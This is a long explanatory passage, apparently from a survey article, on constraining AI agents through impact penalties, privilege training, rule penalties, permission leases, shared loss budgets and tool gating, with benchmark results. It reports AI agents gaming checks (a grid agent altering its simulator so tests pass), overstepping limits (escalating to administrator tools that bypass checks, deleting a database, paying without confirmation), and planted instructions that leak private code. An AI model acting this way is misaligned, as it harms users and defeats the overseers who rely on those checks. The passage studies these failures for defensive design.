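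One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid works as well as before. If it is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests, it may loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes reduce outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

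The theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true reward:

bits ≥ D(V†, b) / p.

Here b is the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary function, plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(v, b) = v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)).

The last quantity, p, is the chance that a capable agent trying to produce the most attainable outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in.

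Dividing by p, the chance that a given outcome is attainable, accounts for the designers not knowing what will be possible. If they describe only one good outcome, the agent probably can't bring it about, so they need a list of alternatives. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, the agent will go through about 1,000 before it finds one that is.

If V† is 0.5 and b is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must then carry at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. The bound becomes impractical to meet only if good outcomes are far rarer than this. Marklund and colleagues think they are, and suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these figures,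 which are illustrations.

It also depends on several assumptions:

- **Full optimization.** The agent really does maximize the proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that companies usually stop training early and deploy a model that no longer learns, so today's systems don't explicitly maximize anything when in use.
- **A proxy fixed in advance.** Given the true reward, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. Designers who correct the reward as they watch the agent work are outside the theorem, and Marklund and colleagues suggest such learning as one way to avoid the problem.
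- **No link between what is good and what is possible.** Knowing which results an agent could bring about gives no clue to which ones the designers want.
- **Independent outcomes.** Learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since anyone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most blackouts are. A second theorem relaxes it by sorting outcomes into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula stays the same, except that p now refers to reaching at least one outcome in a group. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, p may be as small as before. But if designers care mainly about a few broad distinctions, such as whether the lights stay on, an agent could almost always reach the right group. With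 p at 0.9 and the other numbers as above, the minimum is under 3 bits. The main disagreement is therefore about how finely human preferences divide the possible futures.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that incompetent agents are safe, because a coding agent would need considerable skill even to get a change to the grid's software accepted. That is true when someone reviews the changes, but PocketOS lost its database to a single mistaken call because nothing stopped the agent from deleting it. Marklund and colleagues' harmless baseline therefore seems to depend on the kind of restriction that their model leaves out.

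### Staying close to a default

The paper's more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law, is that an agent with a poor proxy can still be useful if something limits how hard it optimizes. Instead of the single best policy, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

expected proxy reward − λ · KL(P, P₀).

P₀ is a default distribution, spread evenly over the best policies that need no information. KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far P has moved from P₀. Marklund and colleagues put the multiplier on the reward instead of the divergence, which is equivalent. They prove that for any limit on information, however small, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ at which the agent does better than V₀. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some default policies are in fact better than others.

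The guarantee is weak because it doesn't specify how to find the right λ, and "better" could mean only slightly better. The proof builds its proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding random noise, then shows that a slight push toward this proxy helps on average because it favors the better default policies. Still, the paper gives a reason to expect that it helps to keep a language model close to its original version while training it further with rewards, as developers often do.

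This method, which Marklund and colleagues call constraining capabilities, is a penalty inside the agent's objective rather than a capability restriction in the security sense. Nothing outside the agent blocks a request, and an agent that didn't pursue this objective would be unaffected. If the default covers a million policies equally, committing to any one of them incurs a penalty of λ · ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8λ, whether that policy tidies a folder or deletes a database. AUP differs because it penalizes the consequences of an action rather than its distance from usual behavior.

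The theorems don't establish how well permissions would hold up. The first theorem assumes no link between what is possible and what is good, but a good list of permissions creates one, because most of the outcomes it leaves within the agent's reach are acceptable. The designers therefore supply information about their preferences through the checker as well as the reward. A list written without regard to what matters would supply no such information.

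### Does the bound apply to AUP?

AUP also falls outside the theorem as stated, because its penalty depends on the environment. Suppose a button rings a doorbell in one building and cuts off the neighborhood's electricity in another. The designers' true reward and the task reward R are the same in both buildings, but pressing the button changes attainable utility much more in the second. Anyone who knew the true reward could tell from the size of the penalty which building the agent was in, and the theorem covers only proxies that don't provide this information. AUP also scores actions by comparing them with a no-op, while the paper's proxy scores only outcomes.

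This dependence on the environment can help an agent avoid catastrophe. In the grid example, doing nothing keeps performance at the old level, which is above the threshold for catastrophe. A reward function that lists good outcomes in advance can't single out the results of doing nothing, because they vary between environments, but AUP calculates them. If every other action changes some attainable utility, a high enough λ makes the agent do nothing, so it avoids catastrophe even though its reward contains almost no information about what people value. The bound therefore can't hold in general for penalties of this kind.

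That proves safety only for an agent that does no work. Once designers lower λ far enough for the agent to do useful work, safety depends on whether every catastrophic action incurs a larger penalty than the useful ones, which Marklund and colleagues' theorems neither establish nor rule out. Armstrong's subagent would undermine safety even at the high setting of λ, because building it incurs no penalty. The exemption also depends on calculating the penalty in the environment where the agent works. If designers estimated the attainable utilities in a simulator and then froze them, the agent would incur the penalty calculated in the simulator for pressing the button, even in a building where the button cuts off the power.

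## Can language-model agents be trained to use less privilege than they hold?

An office assistant might have one tool that reads its user's calendar and another that searches the whole workspace, including email and files. Either tool can answer a question about Tuesday's meetings. A permission checker could withhold the broader tool, whereas AUP wouldn't penalize the assistant for already having it. Developers could also leave the assistant with both tools and train it to use the narrower one whenever that is enough.

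Training an agent to avoid a broader tool is less secure than withholding the tool, since the tool stays available if the agent malfunctions or obeys a planted instruction. It is also less general than an impact measure, because developers have to decide in advance which tools or actions the agent should avoid.

### How often agents choose the stronger tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how agents choose between such tools. Let p(t) be the privilege level of a tool t, and let U be the set of tools that could do the job and that the agent has not yet ruled out. A choice is *over-privileged* if

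p(chosen tool) > the smallest p(t) of any tool t in U.

The benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with a user's request and six tools, three with lower privilege and three with higher. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself, so no agent needed a higher-privilege tool. Each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error the first time the agent called it and worked after that. The higher-privilege tools always worked. An agent had up to five turns.

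In one scenario, a user asked the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The small open model Qwen3-4B tried the normal enrollment tool and received an error message with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, it called an administrator's tool that forces the enrollment through without the usual checks. It had not yet tried two other normal tools.

Six of the 11 agents made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Most agents were more likely to use administrator authority or bypass a safety check than to choose a tool that affected more people or systems than necessary. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 42.4% for administrator authority, 45.7% for bypassing checks and 13.1% for excessive scope.

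The temporary errors account for many of these choices. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Its total rate was therefore 9.7%, compared with 0.9% for its first choices alone. The 35 escalations after two failed attempts are fairly mild, because an agent that has received errors from two different tools might reasonably suspect a wider fault. They still count under the definition because a third weaker tool is available. Without them, GPT-5.2's rate would be 3.3%.

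### Instructions, safety training and privilege training

The easiest remedy is to instruct the agent in its prompt. Yang and colleagues added a security principle telling agents to prefer tools with minimal privilege and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. This reduced over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened once the lower-privilege tools began to fail, which is when agents most needed the instruction.

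Ordinary safety training didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut a Ministral model's harmfulness score from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a Qwen2.5 model, the harmfulness score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, while the rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Enrolling a student is a harmless request, so training an agent to refuse harmful ones doesn't teach it to use less privilege for that task.

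Yang and colleagues therefore trained models on privilege directly, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate 1,994 worked examples that compared the tools' privileges and treated temporary errors as a reason to retry. In reinforcement learning, it then practiced on 1,199 other requests and received a reward for each attempt, apart from a small adjustment for length and efficiency:

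- 1 for completing the task with lower-privilege tools only;
- 0.3 for turning to a higher-privilege tool after trying all the weaker ones;
- −1 for using a higher-privilege tool before that;
- 0.1 in any other case.

The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Two smaller models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%, and the lower rate was for the version that reasons before it acts. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed between 95.8% and 100.2% of their earlier values.

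This is good evidence that training can change the habit, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to real work. The training scenarios differed from the test scenarios but followed the same design, including weaker tools that fail once and then work. A model could therefore do well by learning to retry once, without learning much about privilege. Even after training, Qwen3-8B chose an over-privileged tool in more than a quarter of scenarios, so anyone who must rule out such choices still has to remove the over-privileged tool.

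### Penalizing forbidden actions

A more general version of the method lets developers penalize any action that software can recognize as bad. Li and Shi (2026) developed it in *RLVP* for agents that make phone calls on a customer's behalf. Such an agent might resolve a billing dispute sooner by phoning outside business hours, so rewarding only the outcome can encourage it to break the rules.

In their method, a fixed rule checks each action against the agent's current situation. The agent receives a penalty λ for a forbidden action and a small credit for a required one, such as checking a precondition. It also receives its usual reward for completing the task.

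The penalty can teach an agent something even when it fails the task. In the type of reinforcement learning that Li and Shi used, a model makes several attempts at one task and learns from how each reward differs from the group's average. If four attempts all fail, their rewards are all 0, so the model learns nothing. Now suppose one of the four also deleted a directory and incurred a penalty of 1. The average is −0.25, so that attempt is 0.75 below average and the others are 0.25 above it. The model becomes less likely to delete directories, although it still hasn't learned to do the task. (The full method scales the two kinds of reward separately and applies the penalty to the action responsible.)

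Li and Shi give four conditions for a penalty of this kind to work:

1. It must target a specific action that software can check. If developers penalize a lack of progress instead, the agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. The reward for completing the task must remain the main incentive. In a theorem-proving test, a penalty with no other reward reduced success to about zero in all three runs, because the model avoided errors by not attempting proofs.
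3. Developers should pair the penalty with credit for the correct action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
4. The agent must be able to discover the correct action, and the rule must be hard to game. In one task, an agent had to read an access file and request access before it could change a protected file. No agent trained on rewards alone ever learned to do this, but adding one demonstration led to perfect success on new examples.

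The fourth condition also rules out using a language model as the judge. When Li and Shi replaced a fixed rule with the model's own judgment of its actions, average violations per attempt rose from 0.38 to 0.94, and the model completed no tasks. They attribute the failure to false alarms, which made up about 6% of the violations the model reported.

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real commands inside isolated containers. The rules penalized destructive commands, such as deleting whole directories or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with the penalty and five times without it:

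| | With the penalty | Reward for the outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |
| Tasks completed | 9.7% | 12.2% |

Destructive actions fell almost sixfold. Productive actions were counted to check that the agent hadn't simply become passive, as an AUP agent does when λ is too high, and the count showed that it had become more active. But this check has limits. In a related experiment on software repair, Li and Shi acknowledge that the rise in productive actions was partly built in, because the method gave credit for them.

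The agents also failed about 90% of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether a competent agent would stay safe without becoming less useful. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, Li and Shi report high success with almost no violations. Independent replication would be particularly valuable because Li works for Pine AI, which sells phone agents, and because, according to the acknowledgments, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the two researchers' direction.

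### Teaching small agents what their tools do

A third study, *Small agents should know what their tools do*, labels tools by their effects instead of their privilege. In its simulated office, EffectWorld, every tool belongs to one of four classes: tools that only calculate, tools that read, tools that make a change someone can correct later, and tools that do something irreversible. The last class includes the tools for deleting an event and for sending an email, which can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

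An agent in EffectWorld must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, read an item's current state before changing it, and never repeat an action if doing so would have a second effect, such as creating a duplicate meeting. Software replays the agent's calls to check these rules. It also fails any attempt that changed something outside the goal, so EffectWorld directly tests for side effects.

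Before training, Qwen3-4B took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and it changed unrelated things in 10% of the tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior, it broke none of the three rules, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%.

The habit of asking for confirmation didn't carry over to new tools. In an online shop whose tools the model had never seen, the untrained model took 7 irreversible actions without confirmation in 547 tasks. Two fine-tuned versions took 24 and 37, although they completed more tasks. When the task was to buy an item, every fine-tuned version paid without asking at least about half the time. *Small agents should know what their tools do* concludes that the models had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools instead of their effects.

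Putting the effect labels in the tool descriptions and varying the tools' names during training reduced the number of unconfirmed actions only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be chance. Training on pairs of good and bad actions gave the lowest number, 5, but task success in the shop was 16.6 percentage points lower than for a model given the same amount of extra training on good examples alone.

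These results are a reason for caution about the other two studies, which tested their trained models mainly on new examples of the kinds of task they were trained on. However, the transfer failures occurred in models with at most 4 billion parameters, and a larger model may apply the concept "irreversible" more reliably.

### What a list of faults gives up

None of the three methods measures how an action changes reachability or attainable utility. Each depends on a judgment that developers make in advance.

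| Method | What counts as a fault | What developers have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege training | using a stronger tool while a weaker one would do | the privilege level of each tool, and which tools are sufficient |
| Penalty on forbidden actions | an action that a rule forbids | the rules, and software to check them |
| Effect training | an unconfirmed irreversible action, a harmful repeat, or a change made without reading first | the effects of each tool |
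| AUP | a change in attainable utility | a baseline, auxiliary reward functions and λ |

Privilege training has one advantage over AUP, in that it defines a fault relative to the task. Using an administrator tool is a fault only if a weaker tool would do. This is much closer to least privilege than a penalty that depends on how long an opportunity will last. But the benchmark guaranteed that the weaker tools were sufficient, whereas an agent in real use has to judge that for itself.

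Penalizing a listed action can also work when the agent is mistaken about the consequences. A rule against dropping databases, for example, penalizes the command during training whatever the agent believes it will do. But an agent that learns to avoid destructive commands on its own machine might not apply that habit to a similar API call to a hosting company, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

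The main drawback is that a list misses any harm nobody thought to include. Labels on individual tools also miss permissions that are dangerous only in combination.

Li and Shi found that some requirements can't be written as rules. In simulated airline customer service, a rule can forbid an agent to change a certain type of ticket, but it can't specify which of the permitted changes a particular customer wants. Rules drawn from the airline's policy never beat the ordinary outcome reward on average. General rules about careful procedure did worse, because the agent learned to satisfy them by making no risky calls.

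### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells the model to take extra care with tool calls that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. One of its examples is an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. To prevent such misunderstandings, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. The Model Spec also lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from mistakes. If two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, the model should default to inaction. Like most impact penalties, this rule assumes that doing nothing is safe.

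Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It says rules make sense when errors are severe enough for predictability to be critical, but warns that training a model on a narrow rule can broadly affect its character. EffectWorld gives a small example of narrow training having unexpected effects. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to decline requests that its tools didn't fit, its unconfirmed irreversible actions in the shop rose from 24 to 64.

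The constitution's first priority concerning gains in power is that Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. An agent that acquired administrator rights to disable its off switch would violate this. But the priority doesn't determine the more ordinary question of whether the office assistant should search the whole workspace for a meeting time, because that search undermines nobody's oversight. OpenAI's instruction to take extra care with irreversible actions doesn't determine it either, since a search changes nothing, and using a tool the user has authorized is arguably within bounds.

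These documents state aims that the models may not always meet. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, and Anthropic writes that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec.

In the tool-choice benchmark, which comes from outside the two companies, Claude 4.6 Sonnet made an over-privileged choice in about 2.6% of scenarios (calculated from the study's breakdown by type of risk), and GPT-5.2 did so in 9.7%. These rates are low, but they don't show that the written guidance was responsible, since GLM-5, from another developer, had a rate of about 8.6%. Serious individual failures can also happen despite a low average, such as the PocketOS deletion by an agent running a Claude model.

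## Can limits and penalties be combined in one system?

An agent can still do harm within its permissions, and a penalty leaves every harmful action available. A combined system could put a fixed limit on an agent's authority and also penalize the agent for whatever it holds or does within that limit. Security researchers proposed such schemes for employees long before language-model agents existed, and several groups adapted them in 2026.

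### From document tokens to hospital budgets

In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, proposed controlling access to secret documents by first deciding how many the country can tolerate losing each year, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The panel argued that this number has to be above zero, because allowing no losses would stop all operations, and that the government should then share information more widely until the risk reaches that level.

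Parkinson and colleagues describe the panel's unit of account, a token, which covered the risk of an average person with Secret clearance having screen-only access to one document for one day. Riskier access, such as printing, required more tokens. The panel considered a paper copy inherently riskier than a single display on a secure terminal, as The Washington Times (2004) reported.

Later schemes added token markets and budgets that employers reset periodically. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) proposes the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues consider the most complete, designed for workplaces such as hospitals. Under ordinary role-based access control, an administrator assigns each employee roles, such as nurse or accountant, with fixed permissions. Hospitals can't predict every need for access, so they often let staff override a refusal. Salim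 and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals in which 17% of accesses to patient records used the override, too many for anyone to audit properly.

Salim and colleagues instead give each employee a limited budget in an invented currency. Each task t has a cost C(t), the most damage its misuse could do, and each role r has a weight W(r), the total cost of all its tasks. The price of doing a task through a role is roughly

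C(t) + W(r)/C(t) − 1.

If C(t) is 10, the task is priced at 10 through a role that contains only that task and at 11.5 through a role with a weight of 25. Employees therefore have a reason to use the weaker role. They can also do tasks outside their roles at a higher price. With a multiplier of 5, an intern would spend 35 of a weekly budget of 200 on a task that is priced at 7 for authorized colleagues. The multiplier is infinite where the rules forbid one person from combining two roles.

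This scheme already combines a limit with a penalty. If each patient record uses 2 units of budget, an employee with 200 units can misuse at most 100 records, whatever their motives. Honest employees also have a reason to economize, but only because they want to keep their budget. Parkinson and colleagues point out that people saved budget partly to avoid an audit, which a language-model agent has no reason to fear. But an agent, unlike a person, can compare how much budget its options would use before every action without getting tired.

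### Elastic least privilege, step by step

Parkinson and colleagues designed *elastic least privilege* to let an agent's authority expand when a task requires it and shrink afterward.

1. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, which cost it nothing.
2. Its owner sets an envelope, the most authority the agent can acquire without a change of policy.
3. The organization's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids certain permissions and combinations at any price. For example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside.
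4. To go above its baseline, the agent applies to an issuer, a piece of ordinary software outside the model. The issuer grants each permission as a lease that expires automatically. In the paper's example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading a resource and 20 minutes for writing to it.
5. The issuer charges the agent's budget for every minute it holds the permission, while the budget refills at a steady rate. The agent can stop the charge by giving the permission back early.
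6. If the budget can't support a new request, the issuer refers the request to the owner. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

The charge per minute is

cost rate = s · Σ hᵢ · wᵢ,

where the sum runs over all permissions the agent holds above its baseline. The weight w reflects how much a permission lets the agent change. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering a resource.

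The multiplier s rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. It equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination's ingredients already in the session. With three ingredients, s is 1.5 after the first and 3 after the second, and the issuer refuses the third. Because s multiplies the whole sum, acquiring a second ingredient also raises the penalty for everything the agent already holds.

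Finally, h increases the penalty for repeated requests. It starts at 1, and in the example each earlier request adds 0.25, an amount that halves every 30 minutes. A burst of requests, whether from a planted instruction or an agent stuck in a loop, soon incurs a high penalty.

### A build fix at three prices

Suppose a coding assistant has to repair a failing build in a public repository. It already reads public issues, which count as untrusted input because anyone can post one, so s is 1.5. Permission to read the code has a weight of 1, so it counts for 1 · 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write has a weight of 3, and writing to a public repository opens an outside channel, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together count for (1 + 3) · 3 = 12 units per minute.

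The assistant first reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access, and the surcharge for a second request raises the rate from 12 to about 14 units per minute. It finishes the repair in another six minutes, which costs 84 units, and gives up both permissions. Parkinson and colleagues compare this plan, which costs 93 units in total, with requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start. The middle row below adds a third plan, calculated from the same prices.

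| Plan | Minutes of write access | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6 | 6 | 93 |
| Read and write for 12 minutes, then release both | 12 | 144 |
| Read and write for 20 minutes | 20 | 240 |

About two-thirds of the saving comes from releasing the permissions promptly, and the rest from reading first. The surcharge slightly discourages reading first, because that plan takes two requests. If finding the fault took less than about 75 seconds, requesting both permissions at once would incur a lower total charge.

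These figures are illustrative. Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings to show how the formula behaves and assumed an assistant that takes prices into account. They have not tested the scheme with a real agent.

### What the issuer enforces and what prices might encourage

The budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over time. Let e(t) be the total weight of the permissions it holds above its baseline at time t. Over any interval from t₀ to t₁,

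∫ e(t) dt ≤ b(t₀) + r · (t₁ − t₀) + Δ,

where b(t₀) is the budget at the start, r is the refill rate and Δ is any extra credit the owner approves. The bound holds because s and h are never below 1, so the agent pays at least e(t) per minute, and because the budget never goes below zero. In the example, a full budget is 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. Without extra credit, the total for an hour can't exceed 900, which is equivalent to holding five write permissions for the whole hour.

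This guarantee holds for any agent, including one hijacked by a planted instruction, but it depends on four assumptions. Every route from the agent to the world must pass through the issuer, the baseline must stay within the ceiling, the labels for untrusted input and sensitive data must be correct, and the issuer must be able to revoke credentials within a known time. Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding, because tools may keep credentials that the issuer never counted.

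Parkinson and colleagues also stress that the bound limits exposure rather than harm. Their second example is based on the GitHub attack described earlier, in which a planted instruction tells an agent to publish its user's private code. The assistant gains read access to eight private repositories before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and it loses all eight, but by then it has had access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The code stays private only because the ceiling prevents the issuer from opening an outside channel in a session that has contained both untrusted text and private data. A disclosure can happen in seconds, so they recommend that the ceiling forbid any authority whose misuse can't be undone, or that the owner approve each use.

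The issuer tells the agent how much each tool it could use would add to its penalty, and how much the permissions it holds but isn't using are adding. This might teach agents to prefer weaker tools, which many models in the tool-selection study failed to do, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. An agent could ignore the penalties, or keep its penalty low by leaving the task unfinished. The penalties could also help an attacker, since a high one may reveal that a resource is sensitive.

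### Paying for authority by the minute

AUP penalizes an agent for acquiring or surrendering authority but not for keeping what it already has. Elastic least privilege penalizes an agent for as long as it holds extra authority, which rewards it for giving that authority up. In the earlier server example, AUP's penalty for taking administrator rights was a hundred times smaller when the opportunity to take them stayed open. Under the elastic scheme, the rights would have a weight of 9 per minute whether or not the opportunity stayed open.

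An agent also can't reduce the charge by destroying what it has access to, as it might under a penalty on influence. Deleting a database, for example, doesn't end the lease on it. But neither scheme charges for permissions that the designers gave the agent at the start. Parkinson and colleagues therefore suggest regular audits of the baseline, with proposals to remove permissions the agent hasn't used and add those it leases in most tasks. The owner would decide whether to accept them.

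The elastic scheme is less general than AUP because it doesn't penalize forms of power other than permissions, such as saved money. It also applies the same penalty for write access whether the agent corrects one line or wipes the folder, so it can't replace an impact penalty for harm the agent does within its permissions.

Its charge comes out of a separate budget and leaves the agent's reward unchanged, so strictly it isn't an impact penalty. The agent has a reason to economize only if running out of budget would keep it from something it is trying to do. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that developers could also train agents with these costs as part of the reward. In the notation used for impact penalties, such an agent would maximize R minus λ times the cost rate. The issuer would still enforce the budget and ceiling, so those limits would hold even if the training failed.

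### Charging for losses that remain

A system needs a measure of how bad an action's effects are to distinguish a small correction from a wiped folder. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes deducting from a budget the loss each action is likely to leave after refunds, repairs and other recovery. All of a company's agents share this budget, and software outside the agents refuses any action that would exceed it. The budget resembles the cap in a constrained decision process, but the software enforces it directly, so nobody has to find the right penalty weight λ.

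Orders that each fall within an agent's limit can together put too much money at risk, and the shared budget addresses this problem. In Mohammadi's simulation, a warning about rising prices leads many of a company's 50 purchasing agents to buy at once. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, but the company tolerates a total exposure of only $250,000 per trading day. The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so the expected loss is 25%. To be cautious, the system charges 52% of the order's value to the budget, so a $15,000 order uses $7,800.

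When only individual orders were limited, total exposure exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times that amount. With the shared budget and correct charges, exposure stayed within the tolerance in every run. However, the company lost business because only 14% of the purchases in the rush went through, and later orders had to wait for the budget to refill.

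Incorrect charges weakened the protection considerably:

| Charges | Runs that exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0% |
| Half the correct amount | 32% |
| Correct for normal days, but recovery falls from 75% to 25% during the rush | 59% |
| Attackers pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |

The third row is the most worrying because it needs no attacker and no mistake about ordinary conditions. Repricing during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. Mohammadi also looked for shared causes in recorded runs of real language-model agents. In AgentDojo, a planted instruction produced the same outside effect in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it. This supports the assumption that many agents may do the same damage at once, but the purchasing results come from simulated agents with constructed prices.

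The system can also miss rare disasters. It penalizes each action according to its loss at the 95th percentile, called *value at risk* in finance. If an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying a database and otherwise does no harm, its loss at the 95th percentile is zero, so it receives no penalty. Mohammadi notes that the design doesn't depend on value at risk and mentions expected shortfall (also called conditional value at risk), which would reflect the danger to the database.

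### Checking for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's action unless the system can find a way to undo it. This is close to the unreachability measure, but POLAR uses a handwritten catalogue of which tools reverse which others to determine whether an action can be undone.

Before each call that would change something, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a partial one loses points for what can't be recovered, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the original call if that score is below 0.80. For example, if the catalogue treated a cancellation fee as a loss of 0.3, a booking with such a fee would score at most 0.7, so POLAR would block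 it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. On the airline tasks, average task reward rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with POLAR for four of the six models. But reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and stronger models often did worse. On the retail tasks, the reward for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

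These figures measure completed work, not prevented harm. An agent could earn more reward because POLAR stopped a real mistake, or because blocking calls in general helped a weak model. The losses are easier to understand, since a customer may want an irreversible change that POLAR would block. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user to confirm instead of refusing, which might avoid some of these losses, but they report no verified comparison of its results.

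### Hiding risky tools

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, combine a strict limit with a penalty weight more directly. Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, decides which tools an agent can see at each step. Software works out possible routes to the goal from a description of what each tool requires and produces, then chooses the route with the lowest

number of steps + λ · (total risk of its tools).

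Risk is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for reversible changes and 4 for irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending money. Suppose a safe route takes five steps and a risky one takes three, one of which uses a tool with a risk of 4. The routes score 5 and 3 + 4λ, where λ is the weight given to risk, so the system chooses the safe one when λ is above 0.5. Iyer and Babu set λ to 2 by default, so one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps.

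The system hides a risky tool until there is trusted evidence of authorization, even if the best route includes that tool. For instance, an assistant can't see the tool for sending email until a separate check has confirmed the recipient. The penalty works outside the agent by influencing which tools the software offers, so unlike AUP, it doesn't require the agent to pursue a penalized reward.

On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the system never exposed a high-risk tool without authorization, and no planted instruction triggered one. Agents still completed tasks that required such tools. Tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when a planted instruction could forge the evidence of authorization. It also doesn't cover misuse of a tool after the system legitimately reveals it, such as sending the wrong message to a confirmed recipient.

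### The untested parts of a combined system

A system that fully combined limits and penalties might use a ceiling for intolerable harms, short leases for ordinary permissions, a shared budget for irreversible losses, and a trained penalty for damage the agent could still do within its permissions. The four 2026 designs include versions of the first three. None of their tests used an agent trained under an impact penalty, so they can't show how much such training would further reduce harm once the limits are in place.

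The effect of visible prices is also unknown. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents under four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to prefer less of it, visible prices without enforcement, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If agents behaved as well with visible prices alone as with an enforced budget, information would be enough to change their habits, whereas improvement only under the enforced budget would mean the benefit came from enforcement.

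Nobody has yet shown that an issuer can account for all of an agent's authority in a real deployment. GitHub can issue tokens that are limited to named repositories and expire after an hour, but leases of a few minutes would need a way to revoke the tokens earlier. In Mohammadi's test, the accounting took only a few millionths of a second per action, but it ran in memory on one machine, without the permanent records and coordination that a company would need.

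The owner's decisions are another weak point. When an agent asks for more than its budget allows, the owner can approve extra credit, which raises Δ in the bound on elevated authority. Parkinson and colleagues hope that owners will judge one request for 22 repositories better than they would judge 22 separate prompts. If owners approved combined requests at the 93% rate reported earlier for permission prompts, the budget would seldom stop a hijacked agent, and only the ceiling would be a firm limit.
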